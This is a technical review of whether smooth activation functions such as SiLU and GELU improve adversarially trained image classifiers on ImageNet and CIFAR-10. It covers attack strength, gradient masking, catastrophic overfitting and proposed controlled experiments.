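The argument gives weaker support to the claim that smoothness itself causes the gain, because that claim requires suitable settings for ReLU as well. Xie and colleagues trained their ImageNet ResNets with a weight decay of 0.0001, the value at which ReLU did worst on CIFAR-10. A low value could favour SiLU both by letting the ReLU network overfit and by leaving SiLU's bend intact. Singla and colleagues used 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, where ReLU with early stopping beat SiLU by 1.65 points. The datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison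 to be conclusive, but training networks with each function on ImageNet at several weight decays would show how much of the nine-point gap depends on weight decay.

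## Whether smooth activations make attacks stronger

Xie and colleagues argued that smoother gradients help the inner step find stronger perturbations, so the network trains on harder examples. Smoother gradients should then also help an attacker at test time, which would lower a smooth network's measured accuracy under attack. If smooth functions hindered attacks instead, the gain over ReLU could be due to gradient masking. Measuring attack strength therefore tests both the explanation and whether the gain is real.

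### Attack strength on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues used PGD-1 to attack two ResNet-50 networks with ReLU, one trained normally and one adversarially. They ran each attack twice, once with ReLU's slope in the backward pass and once with softplus's slope.

| Network | Accuracy, ReLU slope | Accuracy, softplus slope | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 16.9% | 12.9% | −4.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 48.7% | 48.0% | −0.7 |

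The softplus slope strengthened the attack on both networks, but only slightly on the adversarially trained one. PGD-200 cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained ReLU network to 33.0%, 15.7 points below the PGD-1 result, and the softplus slope closed less than a twentieth of that gap. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes the loss around each image closer to linear, as the curvature measurements of Srinivas and colleagues suggest, and ReLU's exact gradient is a better guide where the loss is nearly linear.

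The softplus slope may help more early in training, when the network is not yet robust. Xie and colleagues measured only finished networks, so the size of any early benefit is unknown.

Xie and colleagues' control with PGD-2 is harder to interpret. Training the ReLU network with a second attack step raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1. They concluded that more computation can make up for ReLU's poor gradients in the inner step, but the gain was less than half of the 1.5 points added by using the softplus slope in that step.

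This is odd if only attack strength matters, because a second step probably strengthens the attack by more than 0.7 points. The difference between the two gains is small enough to be chance. Alternatively, the softplus slope may produce perturbations that are more useful for training but not much more harmful to the current network.

### Attacks that bypass ReLU's slope

Research on transfer attacks, which build a perturbation on one network to fool another, gives some support to that second possibility. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduced linear backpropagation, which leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats ReLU's slope as 1 everywhere in the later layers of the backward pass. For multi-step attacks built on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised the share of perturbations that fooled a separate Wide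 ResNet from 64.3% to 91.6%.

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) replaced ReLU's slope with SiLU's during backpropagation. They built perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and tested them on a DenseNet, another convolutional network. The attack success rate was 36.9% with ReLU's slope, 59.3% with linear backpropagation and 62.8% with SiLU's slope.

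Smoothness explains little of this improvement. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced randomly chosen zeros in ReLU's slope with ones. The perturbations transferred better as the share of ones rose, even though the modified slope still jumped between 0 and 1 at random. ReLU therefore hinders these attacks mainly because it blocks the gradient of inactive units, not because its slope has a jump. Softplus with factor 10 still blocks almost all of the gradient at an input of −1, so it should help such attacks much less than SiLU's slope does.

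Better transfer could still matter in adversarial training because the weights change after every batch. Training on perturbations that fool slightly different networks may produce robustness that lasts longer. None of these experiments tests this.

The inner step of adversarial training attacks the same network that supplies the gradient, so direct attacks are a closer comparison. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, linear backpropagation raised the success rate of a single-step attack on the original network from 66.7% to 92.5%. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of attack steps against a normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

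| Attack steps | Success with ReLU's slope | Success with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.0% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 98.7% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |

The advantage shrinks as the number of steps grows, though partly because success cannot exceed 100%.

Li, Guo and colleagues also explain why a wrong slope can give a better direction. They consider a two-layer ReLU network with random weights and n hidden units, and an attack that tries to reach an ideal adversarial example x*. Averaged over the random weights, the ordinary gradient is

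(n/2)(x − x*) + (n/2π)(Θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖) · sin Θ · x)

where Θ is the angle between x and x*. Linear backpropagation leaves only the first term, so each step heads straight for x*. They prove that for small enough steps this brings the attack closer to x* on average. The weights of a trained network are far from random, so the proof suggests a reason for the measured advantage but does not establish it.

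### Catastrophic overfitting

A smooth function could also help the inner step by preventing the network from learning to defeat a weak attack. Tests on ReLU networks that are already trained would not show this benefit.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, the single-step attack without a random start. Around epoch 13, accuracy under PGD-10 suddenly fell while accuracy under FGSM jumped, on both training and test images. Wong and colleagues partly rescued such runs by monitoring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when it collapsed.

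In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the activation function affects this collapse. When they trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, the ReLU network collapsed. SiLU, ELU, softplus and GELU all reduced or prevented the collapse. Parametric softplus became more stable as its factor fell, which suggests that gentle curvature helps. But ELU was more stable than GELU despite its higher peak curvature (1 against about 0.80), so peak curvature isn't the whole explanation.

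Setting 30% of the pixels to zero before computing the attack also prevented the collapse, even with ReLU. The table compares these methods at 8/255, using softplus with factor 2.

| Training attack | Function | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | ReLU | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| FGSM | Softplus | 74.9% | 43.0% |
| FGSM with zeroed pixels | ReLU | 82.4% | 44.2% |
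| FGSM with zeroed pixels | Softplus | 81.1% | 46.1% |
| PGD-10 | ReLU | 82.6% | 48.2% |

Softplus added 1.9 points even when zeroing pixels had already prevented the collapse, so it helped with more than stability. But ReLU with PGD-10 was still 2.1 points ahead of the best single-step result in the table, so a smooth activation did not fully make up for using one attack step instead of ten.

Smooth functions also do not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) trained two ImageNet networks with GELU using FGSM, and both overfitted in this way. This happened even though both networks began with a layer that cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, similar to a change that Li, Liu and colleagues had found stabilizing on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein had to use up to three attack steps for one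 network and two for the other.

Singla and colleagues trained with PGD-10 and studied robust overfitting. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Adversarial Training*, mistakenly credit them with showing that SiLU and LeakyReLU mitigate catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that occurs in single-step training. Li, Liu and colleagues report experiments that support this claim for SiLU, but they did not test LeakyReLU.

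Catastrophic overfitting cannot explain the nine-point gap on ImageNet. It would have reduced the ReLU network's accuracy under PGD-200 to near zero, but Xie and colleagues measured 33.0%.

### One attack step or several in training

If smooth functions help mainly by strengthening a weak attack, their advantage over ReLU should shrink when training uses more attack steps, because the perturbation then depends less on any single gradient. Any benefit to the weight updates could remain.

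Li, Guo and colleagues tried linear backpropagation in adversarial training with five attack steps, using a small CIFAR-10 network. It improved robustness when they used it for the weight updates. Using it for the attack as well added only a little, late in training. Xie and colleagues also found that the weight updates contributed more. The result suggests that the benefit to the attack is small by five steps, but Li, Guo and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD.

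Their results also raise the question of whether gradient size explains any gains in the outer step. Linear backpropagation often produces larger gradients, which act like a higher learning rate. Its advantage in ordinary training disappeared when they normalized the gradients. They did not repeat this check in adversarial training, and Xie and colleagues did not report a similar check for the softplus slope.

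No experiment described here varies both the activation function and the number of attack steps while keeping everything else fixed. The closest evidence is a comparison of separate ImageNet experiments. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) used PGD-1 to train ResNet-50 networks that differed only in whether they used ReLU or GELU. Croce and Hein made the same comparison with FGSM training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made it with PGD-3 training. The results are all for perturbations of up to 4/255, measured with AutoAttack or, for Croce and Hein, its two PGD variants.

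| Experiment | Training attack | ReLU | GELU | GELU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | PGD-1 | 26.4% | 35.5% | 9.1 |
| Croce and Hein, standard first layer | FGSM | 28.1% | 29.6% | 1.5 |
| Croce and Hein, patch-based first layer | FGSM | 27.4% | 33.4% | 6.0 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | PGD-3 | 31.6% | 32.6% | 1.0 |

The number of steps cannot be the only thing that affects GELU's lead. The first and last rows appear to strongly support the idea that the lead shrinks with more steps, but Croce and Hein found a lead of only 1.5 points with a single step. They trained for 16 epochs, compared with 100 for Bai and colleagues, and used a different optimizer. Croce and Hein also used only 1,000 test images, so each of their accuracies is uncertain by nearly three points.

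Croce and Hein also compared Bai and colleagues' GELU network with one they had trained themselves using two steps. Both had a robust accuracy of 36.7% on the same 1,000 images. The training recipes differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the second step, but it gives no sign that GELU benefits from one. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, ReLU gained only 0.6 points from PGD-2. Moving from one step to two therefore seems unlikely to close a nine-point gap.

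Two CIFAR-10 results are somewhat better matched, because Li, Liu and colleagues took their training settings from Pang and colleagues. Li, Liu and colleagues used single-step training with zeroed pixels, and softplus raised accuracy under PGD-50 by 1.2 points. Pang and colleagues trained with PGD-10, and softplus raised accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.7 points. The networks, softplus factors and choice of checkpoint still differed, and the half-point gap is too small to show that softplus helps less with PGD-10 training.

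### Checks for gradient masking

If smooth activation functions made PGD miss harmful perturbations, the robust accuracy of networks using them should fall towards that of ReLU networks under stronger attacks. Xie and colleagues tested their SiLU ResNet-50 with increasing numbers of attack steps at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy of the SiLU network |
|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 48.7% |
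| PGD-10 | 43.7% |
| PGD-50 | 42.7% |
| PGD-200 | 42.3% |

Accuracy fell by five points between 5 and 10 attack steps but by only 0.4 points between 50 and 200, so more steps of the same attack would make little difference. A reliable test requires this convergence, but convergence alone is not enough, because PGD can also level off when gradients are masked.

Xie and colleagues also increased the perturbation limit. Accuracy dropped by more than 25 points at 8/255 and reached zero at 16/255, so the gradients were useful enough for the attack to succeed on every image at the larger limit. This rules out severe gradient masking, but a milder form could still be present at 4/255.

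Bai and colleagues provide the more informative test, since they ran the same attacks on their ReLU and GELU networks.

| Attack | ReLU | GELU | GELU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.3 |
| PGD-10 | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.8 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.8 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.0 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.1 |

GELU's lead over ReLU grows with every stronger attack, whereas gradient masking by GELU would make it shrink. Weak attacks therefore understate the gap between the two networks. Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a Wide ResNet, where softplus was slightly behind ReLU under PGD-10 but half a point ahead under AutoAttack.

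The table also gives some support to the claim that attacks work better on smooth networks. Between PGD-5 and PGD-100, the GELU network lost 3.7 points and the ReLU network lost 6.4, so five steps came closer to the 100-step result on the GELU network. SiLU doesn't clearly share this property, since the SiLU network of Xie and colleagues lost 6.4 points between PGD-5 and PGD-200.

Cihang Xie, the first author of the 2020 paper, also co-authored the paper by Bai and colleagues, so an outside check is valuable. Croce and Hein retested the GELU network with AutoAttack's two PGD variants, then with FAB and Square Attack. Robust accuracy at 4/255 stayed at 36.7% when FAB and Square Attack were added, so they broke none of the images that had survived PGD. Square Attack has a limited number of tries and can also miss perturbations, but its results showed no sign of masking.

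This evidence makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for GELU's gain on ImageNet. The evidence for SiLU is less complete, because Xie and colleagues tested their SiLU network only with PGD. However, when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, SiLU was still 1.8 points ahead of ReLU after PGD-3 training.

### Deliberately discontinuous functions

Some researchers have instead made activation functions less smooth. The k-winners-take-all function keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can change which outputs are kept, so the layer's output can jump, whereas in ReLU only the slope jumps. Networks with this function looked robust at first because the loss was too jagged for PGD to optimize effectively, but stronger attacks later broke them.

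Xie and colleagues describe the same problem in defences that round inputs to a few discrete levels. These defences fail when the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Attacking a ReLU network with the softplus slope is a similar test, and it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.7 points. ReLU's kink therefore does little to weaken a single-step attack.

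### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train ReLU, softplus and SiLU networks with 1, 2, 5 and 10 attack steps, using several random seeds. Weight decay would be tuned for each combination, and the rest of the recipe would stay the same. The experiment should also include ReLU runs that use the softplus slope only when generating the attack.

During training, the researchers would compare the loss from the training attack with the loss from a much stronger attack on the same network. If smooth functions work by strengthening the training attack, the two losses should be closer on smooth networks than on ReLU networks, and the smooth networks' lead over ReLU should shrink as the number of attack steps grows. A lead that persists at 10 steps would suggest better weight updates or a more robust finished network. To check for gradient masking, the researchers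 would test every network with AutoAttack and report Square Attack separately, with more tries.

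## Whether smoothness, curvature or negative inputs explain the effect

ReLU and SiLU differ in smoothness, curvature and their output for negative inputs, so comparing only these two can't show which difference makes SiLU more robust on ImageNet. Experiments that change one property and keep the others as constant as possible are more useful.

### SmoothReLU, ELU and CELU on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU to remove ReLU's kink without changing its output for negative inputs:

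SmoothReLU(x) = x − (1/α) · ln(1 + αx) if x ≥ 0, and 0 if x < 0

For positive inputs, SmoothReLU's slope is αx/(1 + αx), which rises from 0 towards 1. Each layer learns its own positive α. On ImageNet, SmoothReLU reached 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 33.0% for ReLU. Both functions have zero output and zero gradient for every negative input, so neither negative outputs nor gradients through inactive units can explain the 7.3-point gain.

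Xie and colleagues also ran the opposite test, adding a kink to a smooth function. They compared two functions that differ only for negative inputs:

ELU(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α · (exp(x) − 1) if x < 0

CELU(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α · (exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Just below zero, ELU has slope α and CELU has slope 1, so only CELU stays smooth when α moves away from 1. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut ELU's robust accuracy by 7.9 points, from 41.1% to 33.2%, but cut CELU's by only 0.5 points. At α = 2 both functions level off at −2, so the more negative outputs don't explain ELU's drop.

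CELU is a weaker control than it seems because it is standard ELU (α = 1) with the input divided by CELU's α and the output multiplied by it. Batch normalization and the next layer can undo this rescaling, so α should matter little. They can't remove the kink that ELU has at zero when its α differs from 1. But ELU with α = 2 is also twice as steep just below zero as above it, which could cause separate problems. Values between 0 and 1 would make a cleaner test, because ELU with α = 0 is ReLU and the kink shrinks steadily as α rises to 1.

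The table compares the ImageNet results.

| Function | Robust accuracy | Size of slope jump at zero | Activation curvature | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.0% | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| ELU, α = 2 | 33.2% | 1 | undefined | −2 |
| Softplus, factor 10 | 38.7% | none | 2.5 | above 0 |
| SmoothReLU | 40.3% | none | 400 at the start | 0 |
| CELU, α = 2 | 40.6% | none | 0.5 | −2 |
| ELU, α = 1 | 41.1% | none | 1 | −1 |
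| SiLU | 42.3% | none | 0.5 | −0.28 |

The two functions with a kink score about 33%, and every smooth function scores at least 5.5 points higher. A function's lowest output has no clear relation to its robustness.

The evidence for curvature is mixed. ReLU and ELU with α = 2 have slope jumps of the same size and nearly the same robust accuracy, as expected if the size of the jump matters. Among the smooth functions with a fixed shape, softplus bends most sharply and has the lowest robust accuracy. But Singla and colleagues propose counting a slope jump of 1 as a curvature of 1. ReLU should then match ELU with α = 1, but its robust accuracy is 8.1 points lower.

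These results all come from one group and one training recipe, whose low weight decay may have favoured smooth functions.

### Did SmoothReLU stay sharp?

Among the ImageNet results, SmoothReLU's is the hardest to explain by low curvature. The function's second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals α, and Xie and colleagues started α at 400. That is 160 times the maximum for their softplus, yet SmoothReLU scored 1.6 points higher.

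SmoothReLU with α = 400 is almost identical to ReLU. Its slope is 0.8 at an input of 0.01 and 0.98 at 0.1. If a unit's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope differs from ReLU's by more than 0.2 for only about 0.4% of inputs, compared with about 11% for softplus with factor 10. It would be surprising if SmoothReLU's smaller change to ReLU produced the larger gain.

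A more likely explanation is that α fell during training. Xie and colleagues don't report the values it reached, but weight decay could have lowered it quickly. With the usual ImageNet settings (a learning rate of 0.1 for batches of 256, and momentum of 0.9), a weight decay of 0.0001 would by itself halve α about every 1.4 epochs. α would fall from 400 to 14 in about seven epochs, and SmoothReLU's slope would then differ from ReLU's by more than 0.2 for as many inputs as softplus's does. The loss would do little to counteract this decay at first, because lowering α from 400 to 399 changes the output at an input of 1 by only about 0.00003.

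This argument assumes that the recipe applied weight decay to α. If it did not, α may have stayed high, and the SmoothReLU result would be strong evidence that even very slight smoothing helps. The learned values of α would show whether it stayed high.

Softplus with factor 1,000 has a continuous slope everywhere, but Srinivas and colleagues used it as a stand-in for ReLU. An attack moves a unit's input by a finite amount, and a bend much narrower than that amount acts like a kink. Smoothness should therefore help only when the bend is wide enough relative to the change in input.

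### LeakyReLU on CIFAR-10

Singla and colleagues used LeakyReLU to test whether low curvature reduces overfitting even without smoothness. They kept the settings of their other CIFAR-10 experiments and reported accuracy at the end of training.

| Slope k for negative inputs | Slope jump | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.74% | 48.71% | 4.0 | 79.56% |
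| 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.06% | 49.62% | 13.4 | 83.56% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 69.64% | 49.34% | 20.3 | 84.21% |
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 82.46% | 49.47% | 33.0 | 83.73% |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 85.89% | 48.16% | 37.7 | 83.01% |

Reducing the jump in slope from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the gap from 33.0 to 4.0 points, although the function still has a kink. A network therefore doesn't need a smooth activation function to overfit less. But the best LeakyReLU network is only 0.15 points more robust than the ReLU network on test images.

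Some of Singla and colleagues' parametric SiLU networks fitted the training images about as closely as a LeakyReLU network did. The sweep therefore also allows a comparison of smooth and non-smooth activations at a similar level of fit, which they did not make.

| Function with a kink | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Parametric SiLU | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
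| LeakyReLU, k = 0.2 | 69.64% | 49.34% | factor 2 | 69.65% | 49.60% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.47% | factor 4 | 83.00% | 49.92% |

The smooth functions lead by 0.3 and 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance in single runs. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 training, smoothness seems to add little when the fit is equally close.

Dai and colleagues tested another function with a kink, ReBLU. It returns zero for negative inputs and x + α · (√(x² + 1) − 1) for positive ones, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, as ReLU's does, whatever the value of α. Robustness rose with α and exceeded that of ReLU. With a learned α and generated training images, however, ReBLU beat ReLU by only 0.35 points on WRN-28-10.

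Another of their functions, PReLU+, multiplies ReLU's output by a learned constant, which doesn't change what the network can compute. It still scored 0.8 points below ReLU on ResNet-18 without extra data, so differences of this size can arise from optimization or chance.

### LiSHT and the limits of peak curvature

LiSHT, defined as x · tanh(x), shows that smoothness does not guarantee robustness. Singla and colleagues found that it trailed ReLU on CIFAR-10 by 2.0 points at the end of training and by 0.8 points with early stopping. On CIFAR-100, it trailed by 3.4 points with early stopping. They attributed these results to LiSHT's high curvature of 2.

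However, LiSHT also gives x and −x the same output, unlike the other functions they tested. The formulas make it possible to separate this property from curvature:

x · tanh(x) = 2 · x · sigmoid(2x) − x

LiSHT is therefore twice parametric SiLU with factor 2, minus a straight line. The next layer can compensate for the doubling, and subtracting a line doesn't change the second derivative, so the two functions have the same curvature at every input apart from the doubling. Yet LiSHT reached 92.3% robust training accuracy with a gap of 45.1 points, while parametric SiLU with factor 2 reached 69.7% with a gap of 20.1.

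The difference must come from the straight-line part, which SiLU has and LiSHT lacks. How closely a network fits its training images seems to depend on how large the bend is compared with that part, as well as on how sharp it is. LeakyReLU fits this description, because it equals

((1 + k)/2) · x + ((1 − k)/2) · |x|

Raising k strengthens the line and weakens the bend.

Peak curvature also wrongly predicts that ELU will be more robust than SiLU. ELU's peak curvature is twice SiLU's, but its slope changes less over a typical range of inputs. Between −1 and +1, the slope rises by 0.46 for plain softplus, 0.63 for ELU, 0.86 for SiLU and 1 for ReLU. The WRN-28-10 networks that Dai and colleagues trained with generated images rank in the same order, with robust accuracies of 49.1%, 50.8%, 55.1% and 59.3%.

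The change in slope over this range isn't a complete measure either. Raising the factor in parametric SiLU from 2 to 10 reduces the change in slope slightly, from 1.18 to 1.00, but robust training accuracy rose from 70% to 89% in the sweep by Singla and colleagues. The sharpness of the bend near zero must also matter.

Yu and colleagues explain why too sharp a bend could hurt by looking at the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. For a single hidden unit with output f = v · σ(w·x) and squared loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative for weight wᵢ is

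(v · σ′ · xᵢ)² + (f − y) · v · σ″ · xᵢ²

In the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, the second term multiplies the activation function's second derivative σ″ by the prediction error f − y. Adversarial training leaves large errors, so this term can stay large. Yu and colleagues measured the root mean square of the loss's second derivatives over all weights. It was lowest at activation curvatures between 4 and 10, where robust accuracy peaked, and higher outside that range. Small second derivatives mean a flatter loss surface, which earlier research links to better performance on new images.

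The formula explains the rise above 10 more easily than the rise below 4, where σ″ is small. Nearly linear networks may have larger prediction errors, which would raise the second term again. The match between flatness and robustness is also only a correlation.

Still, every function in their sweep was smooth, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by more than six points, so smoothness alone can't explain that variation.

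### Do negative outputs matter?

There is only weak evidence for Pang and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 networks do better with activation functions that have no negative outputs, which they call "zero truncation". They used a lower weight decay for most functions with negative outputs than for ReLU. LeakyReLU, which also has negative outputs but had the same weight decay as ReLU, scored only 0.33 points lower.

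The sign of the output is also an unlikely cause in principle. Adding 1 to ELU makes its output nonnegative, but the next layer can cancel the added constant. Networks using ELU and ELU + 1 can therefore compute the same functions, apart from small effects where convolutions pad the edges of an image with zeros. If one trains better than the other, the difference must come from optimization.

The next layer can't cancel the shape of the function for negative inputs. In Dai and colleagues' 2022 search over activation shapes, a constant zero for negative inputs worked best. This supports a version of Pang and colleagues' claim for CIFAR-10, although ReLU's flatness for negative inputs may matter more than the sign of its outputs.

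The result is reversed on ImageNet, where ELU beat ReLU by about eight points. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found ELU three points behind ReLU on ResNet-18 and about eight behind on WRN-28-10. SiLU, which also returns negative values, was the best function in the ImageNet table. Some functions with negative outputs beat ReLU on CIFAR-10 too. GELU did so in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, and CELU did so only under PGD in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*.

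Yu and colleagues found that parametric softplus, which never returns a negative value, closely matched parametric SiLU, which does, at every curvature below 15. This is weak evidence at high curvature, because SiLU's dip below zero shrinks as curvature increases, reaching only −0.02 at a curvature of 7. The match at a curvature of 0.5 is stronger evidence, because the dip there reaches −0.28.

### Overfitting and underfitting

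Low curvature might help networks that overfit but reduce accuracy in networks that already struggle to fit their training images, which would explain the conflicting results. Several CIFAR results support this. On CIFAR-100, where ReLU overfitted severely, SiLU was 5.5 points ahead of ReLU at the end of training. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, SiLU and ELU had higher training error than ReLU and were less robust.

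ELU's results in the two versions of the paper by Dai and colleagues also fit this explanation. In the 2021 version, ELU beat ReLU by 2.2 points on ResNet-18 without extra data. In the 2022 version, where ReLU probably overfitted less, ELU trailed ReLU by 3.0 points.

Other results contradict the idea:

- In the parametric SiLU sweep by Singla and colleagues, the network with the largest gap was also the most robust on test images.
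- Larger networks can fit their training images more closely, so low curvature should help them more. But in the 2022 results of Dai and colleagues, SiLU was further behind ReLU on WRN-28-10 than on the much smaller ResNet-18.
- Robust overfitting is worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so the best curvature should be lower there. Yu and colleagues found the same best range, 4 to 10, on both datasets, although their training methods may have limited overfitting.
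- Stutz and colleagues found that SiLU raised robust accuracy on both training and test images, which regularization would not normally do.

The explanation is least clear for ImageNet, the most important case. The ReLU network showed signs of overfitting in longer training, so SiLU could be helping as a regularizer. But using the softplus slope in the outer step improved both the fit and robust accuracy, so at least part of the benefit came from a better fit. Comparing the two activations' robust accuracy on the ImageNet training images would show which effect dominates when SiLU fully replaces ReLU. If SiLU works mainly as a regularizer, its robust accuracy on those images should be lower than ReLU's.

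### Varying the properties separately

A smoothed version of LeakyReLU would allow a direct test:

f(x) = kx + (1 − k) · (1/a) · ln(1 + exp(ax))

The slope of f rises from k to 1, and its curvature is (1 − k) · a/4. As a grows, f approaches LeakyReLU, whose slope jumps by 1 − k at zero. Researchers could change the slope for negative inputs while holding curvature fixed by adjusting a. For example, k = 0 with a = 28 and k = 0.5 with a = 56 both give a curvature of 7. Adding a constant to f would separately test whether the sign of the output matters.

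The experiment should use both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, several random seeds, and weight decay tuned for each function. Fixing batch normalization's scale at 1 would stop the network from changing the curvature during training. If peak curvature matters, settings with the same curvature should be equally robust whatever the value of k, the slope for negative inputs. If that slope matters, robustness should differ between them. If the kink reduces robustness, robustness should fall as a becomes very large, and it should fall less at k = 0.5, where the limiting kink is half the size it is at k = 0.

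A first step that takes less compute would be to train a network with LeakyReLU (k = 0.5) on ImageNet using the recipe of Xie and colleagues. Its robust accuracy should stay near ReLU's 33% if any kink spoils the gradients, but be well above that if the size of the slope jump matters.

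## Whether the advantage holds with more data and longer training on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust overfitting limits any network trained on them alone. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks therefore train on extra photographs or generated images, often for hundreds of epochs, and the leading ones use SiLU. SiLU's advantage over ReLU should shrink as the data grows if it comes mainly from limiting overfitting, but it could last if it comes from improving the gradients.

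### Six functions with and without extra photographs

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al.) compares activation functions in a WRN-28-10, using ordinary adversarial training with PGD-10 and no weight averaging. Some networks were trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and others also on 500,000 TinyImages photographs labelled by a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack's two PGD variants and another multi-step attack.

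| Function | CIFAR-10 only | Lead over ReLU | With extra photographs | Lead over ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80% | | 58.41% | |
| LeakyReLU | 51.00% | +0.20 | 58.55% | +0.14 |
| SiLU | 51.40% | +0.60 | 59.54% | +1.13 |
| GELU | 50.66% | −0.14 | 59.37% | +0.96 |
| Softplus | 50.61% | −0.19 | 57.83% | −0.58 |
| ELU | 49.20% | −1.60 | 56.48% | −1.93 |

The paper's text puts SiLU's lead without extra data at 0.8 points, but its own table gives 0.60.

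Gowal and colleagues trained the ReLU network ten times in each setting and report a spread of ±0.23 points without the photographs and ±0.25 with them. For each other function, they trained two networks and reported the one that did better on held-out images, which slightly favours the alternatives. If all six functions were equally good and the spread is one standard deviation, the best of the other five would finish up to 0.4 points ahead of ReLU on average. SiLU's lead of 0.60 without the photographs is not far above that, so luck may have contributed. The lead of 1.13 with the photographs is about 4.5 times the spread, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

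They did not tune the settings for each activation function. They varied the weight decay of their ReLU baseline and found that 0.0005 worked best with and without the photographs. SiLU might have done better with a weight decay tuned for it.

SiLU's lead over ReLU grew with more data, and GELU went from slightly behind ReLU to almost a point ahead. If these functions helped only by limiting overfitting, we would expect more data to shrink their advantage. Smoothness can't be the whole reason either, because softplus and ELU are also smooth and fell further behind ReLU.

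### SiLU's share of the 65.88% network

The paper is better known for a WRN-70-16 network with 267 million parameters that reached 65.88% robust accuracy, more than six points above the previous record. This network combines SiLU with several other changes. Gowal and colleagues had tested most of these changes separately on the ReLU baseline with extra photographs, which scored 58.41%.

| Single change to the baseline | Gain in robust accuracy |
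|---|---|
| Larger network (WRN-46-20, the largest in the separate tests) | +2.7 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +1.1 |
| TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training | +1.0 |
| 70% extra photographs in each batch instead of 50% | +1.0 |
| Weight averaging | +0.7 |
| A newly selected set of 500,000 photographs | +0.7 |

These gains add up to about 7.3 points, close to the 7.5-point difference between the baseline and the final network. By this rough estimate, SiLU contributed about 15% of the improvement.

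The estimate assumes that SiLU's lead holds under the other changes. It may not, since softplus helped Qin and colleagues' networks under ordinary adversarial training but not under TRADES. Gowal and colleagues report no ReLU version of their final network, which used the combined recipe that later teams adopted.

### How SiLU became the default

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) kept the SiLU networks and found that CutMix, a data augmentation that replaces part of one image with part of another, improves robustness when combined with weight averaging. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) improved on the DeepMind team's best result without extra data, 57.20%, by 2.87 points through augmentation.

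In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used Rebuffi and colleagues' code and almost the same training pipeline, with SiLU networks throughout. Their main change was to generate the extra images with a newer diffusion model, a type of network that produces images by removing noise step by step. A WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million of these images reached 70.69%. They also varied the batch size, label smoothing, TRADES penalty strength and augmentation method, but the main text includes no ReLU network.

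Their results do show how SiLU networks behave as data and training time grow. Without generated images, a WRN-28-10 peaked at 54.6% after 86 of 400 epochs and ended at 44.9%. SiLU therefore did little to prevent robust overfitting in this network, although Singla and colleagues' SiLU ResNet-18 had lost only half a point on CIFAR-10. With 20 million generated images, the overfitting disappeared and longer training kept helping:

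| Epochs | Robust accuracy with 20 million generated images |
|---|---|
| 400 | 63.7% |
| 800 | 65.7% |
| 1,600 | 67.1% |
| 2,400 | 67.3% |

By contrast, Gowal and colleagues found that their ReLU network with 500,000 extra photographs lost 1.4 points when they doubled training from 400 to 800 epochs. This comparison doesn't show that SiLU made the difference, because Wang and colleagues also used far more images, weight averaging and another learning-rate schedule. Training a ReLU network for 2,400 epochs on the same generated images would be especially informative. There would be no overfitting left to prevent, so any remaining advantage for SiLU would need another explanation.

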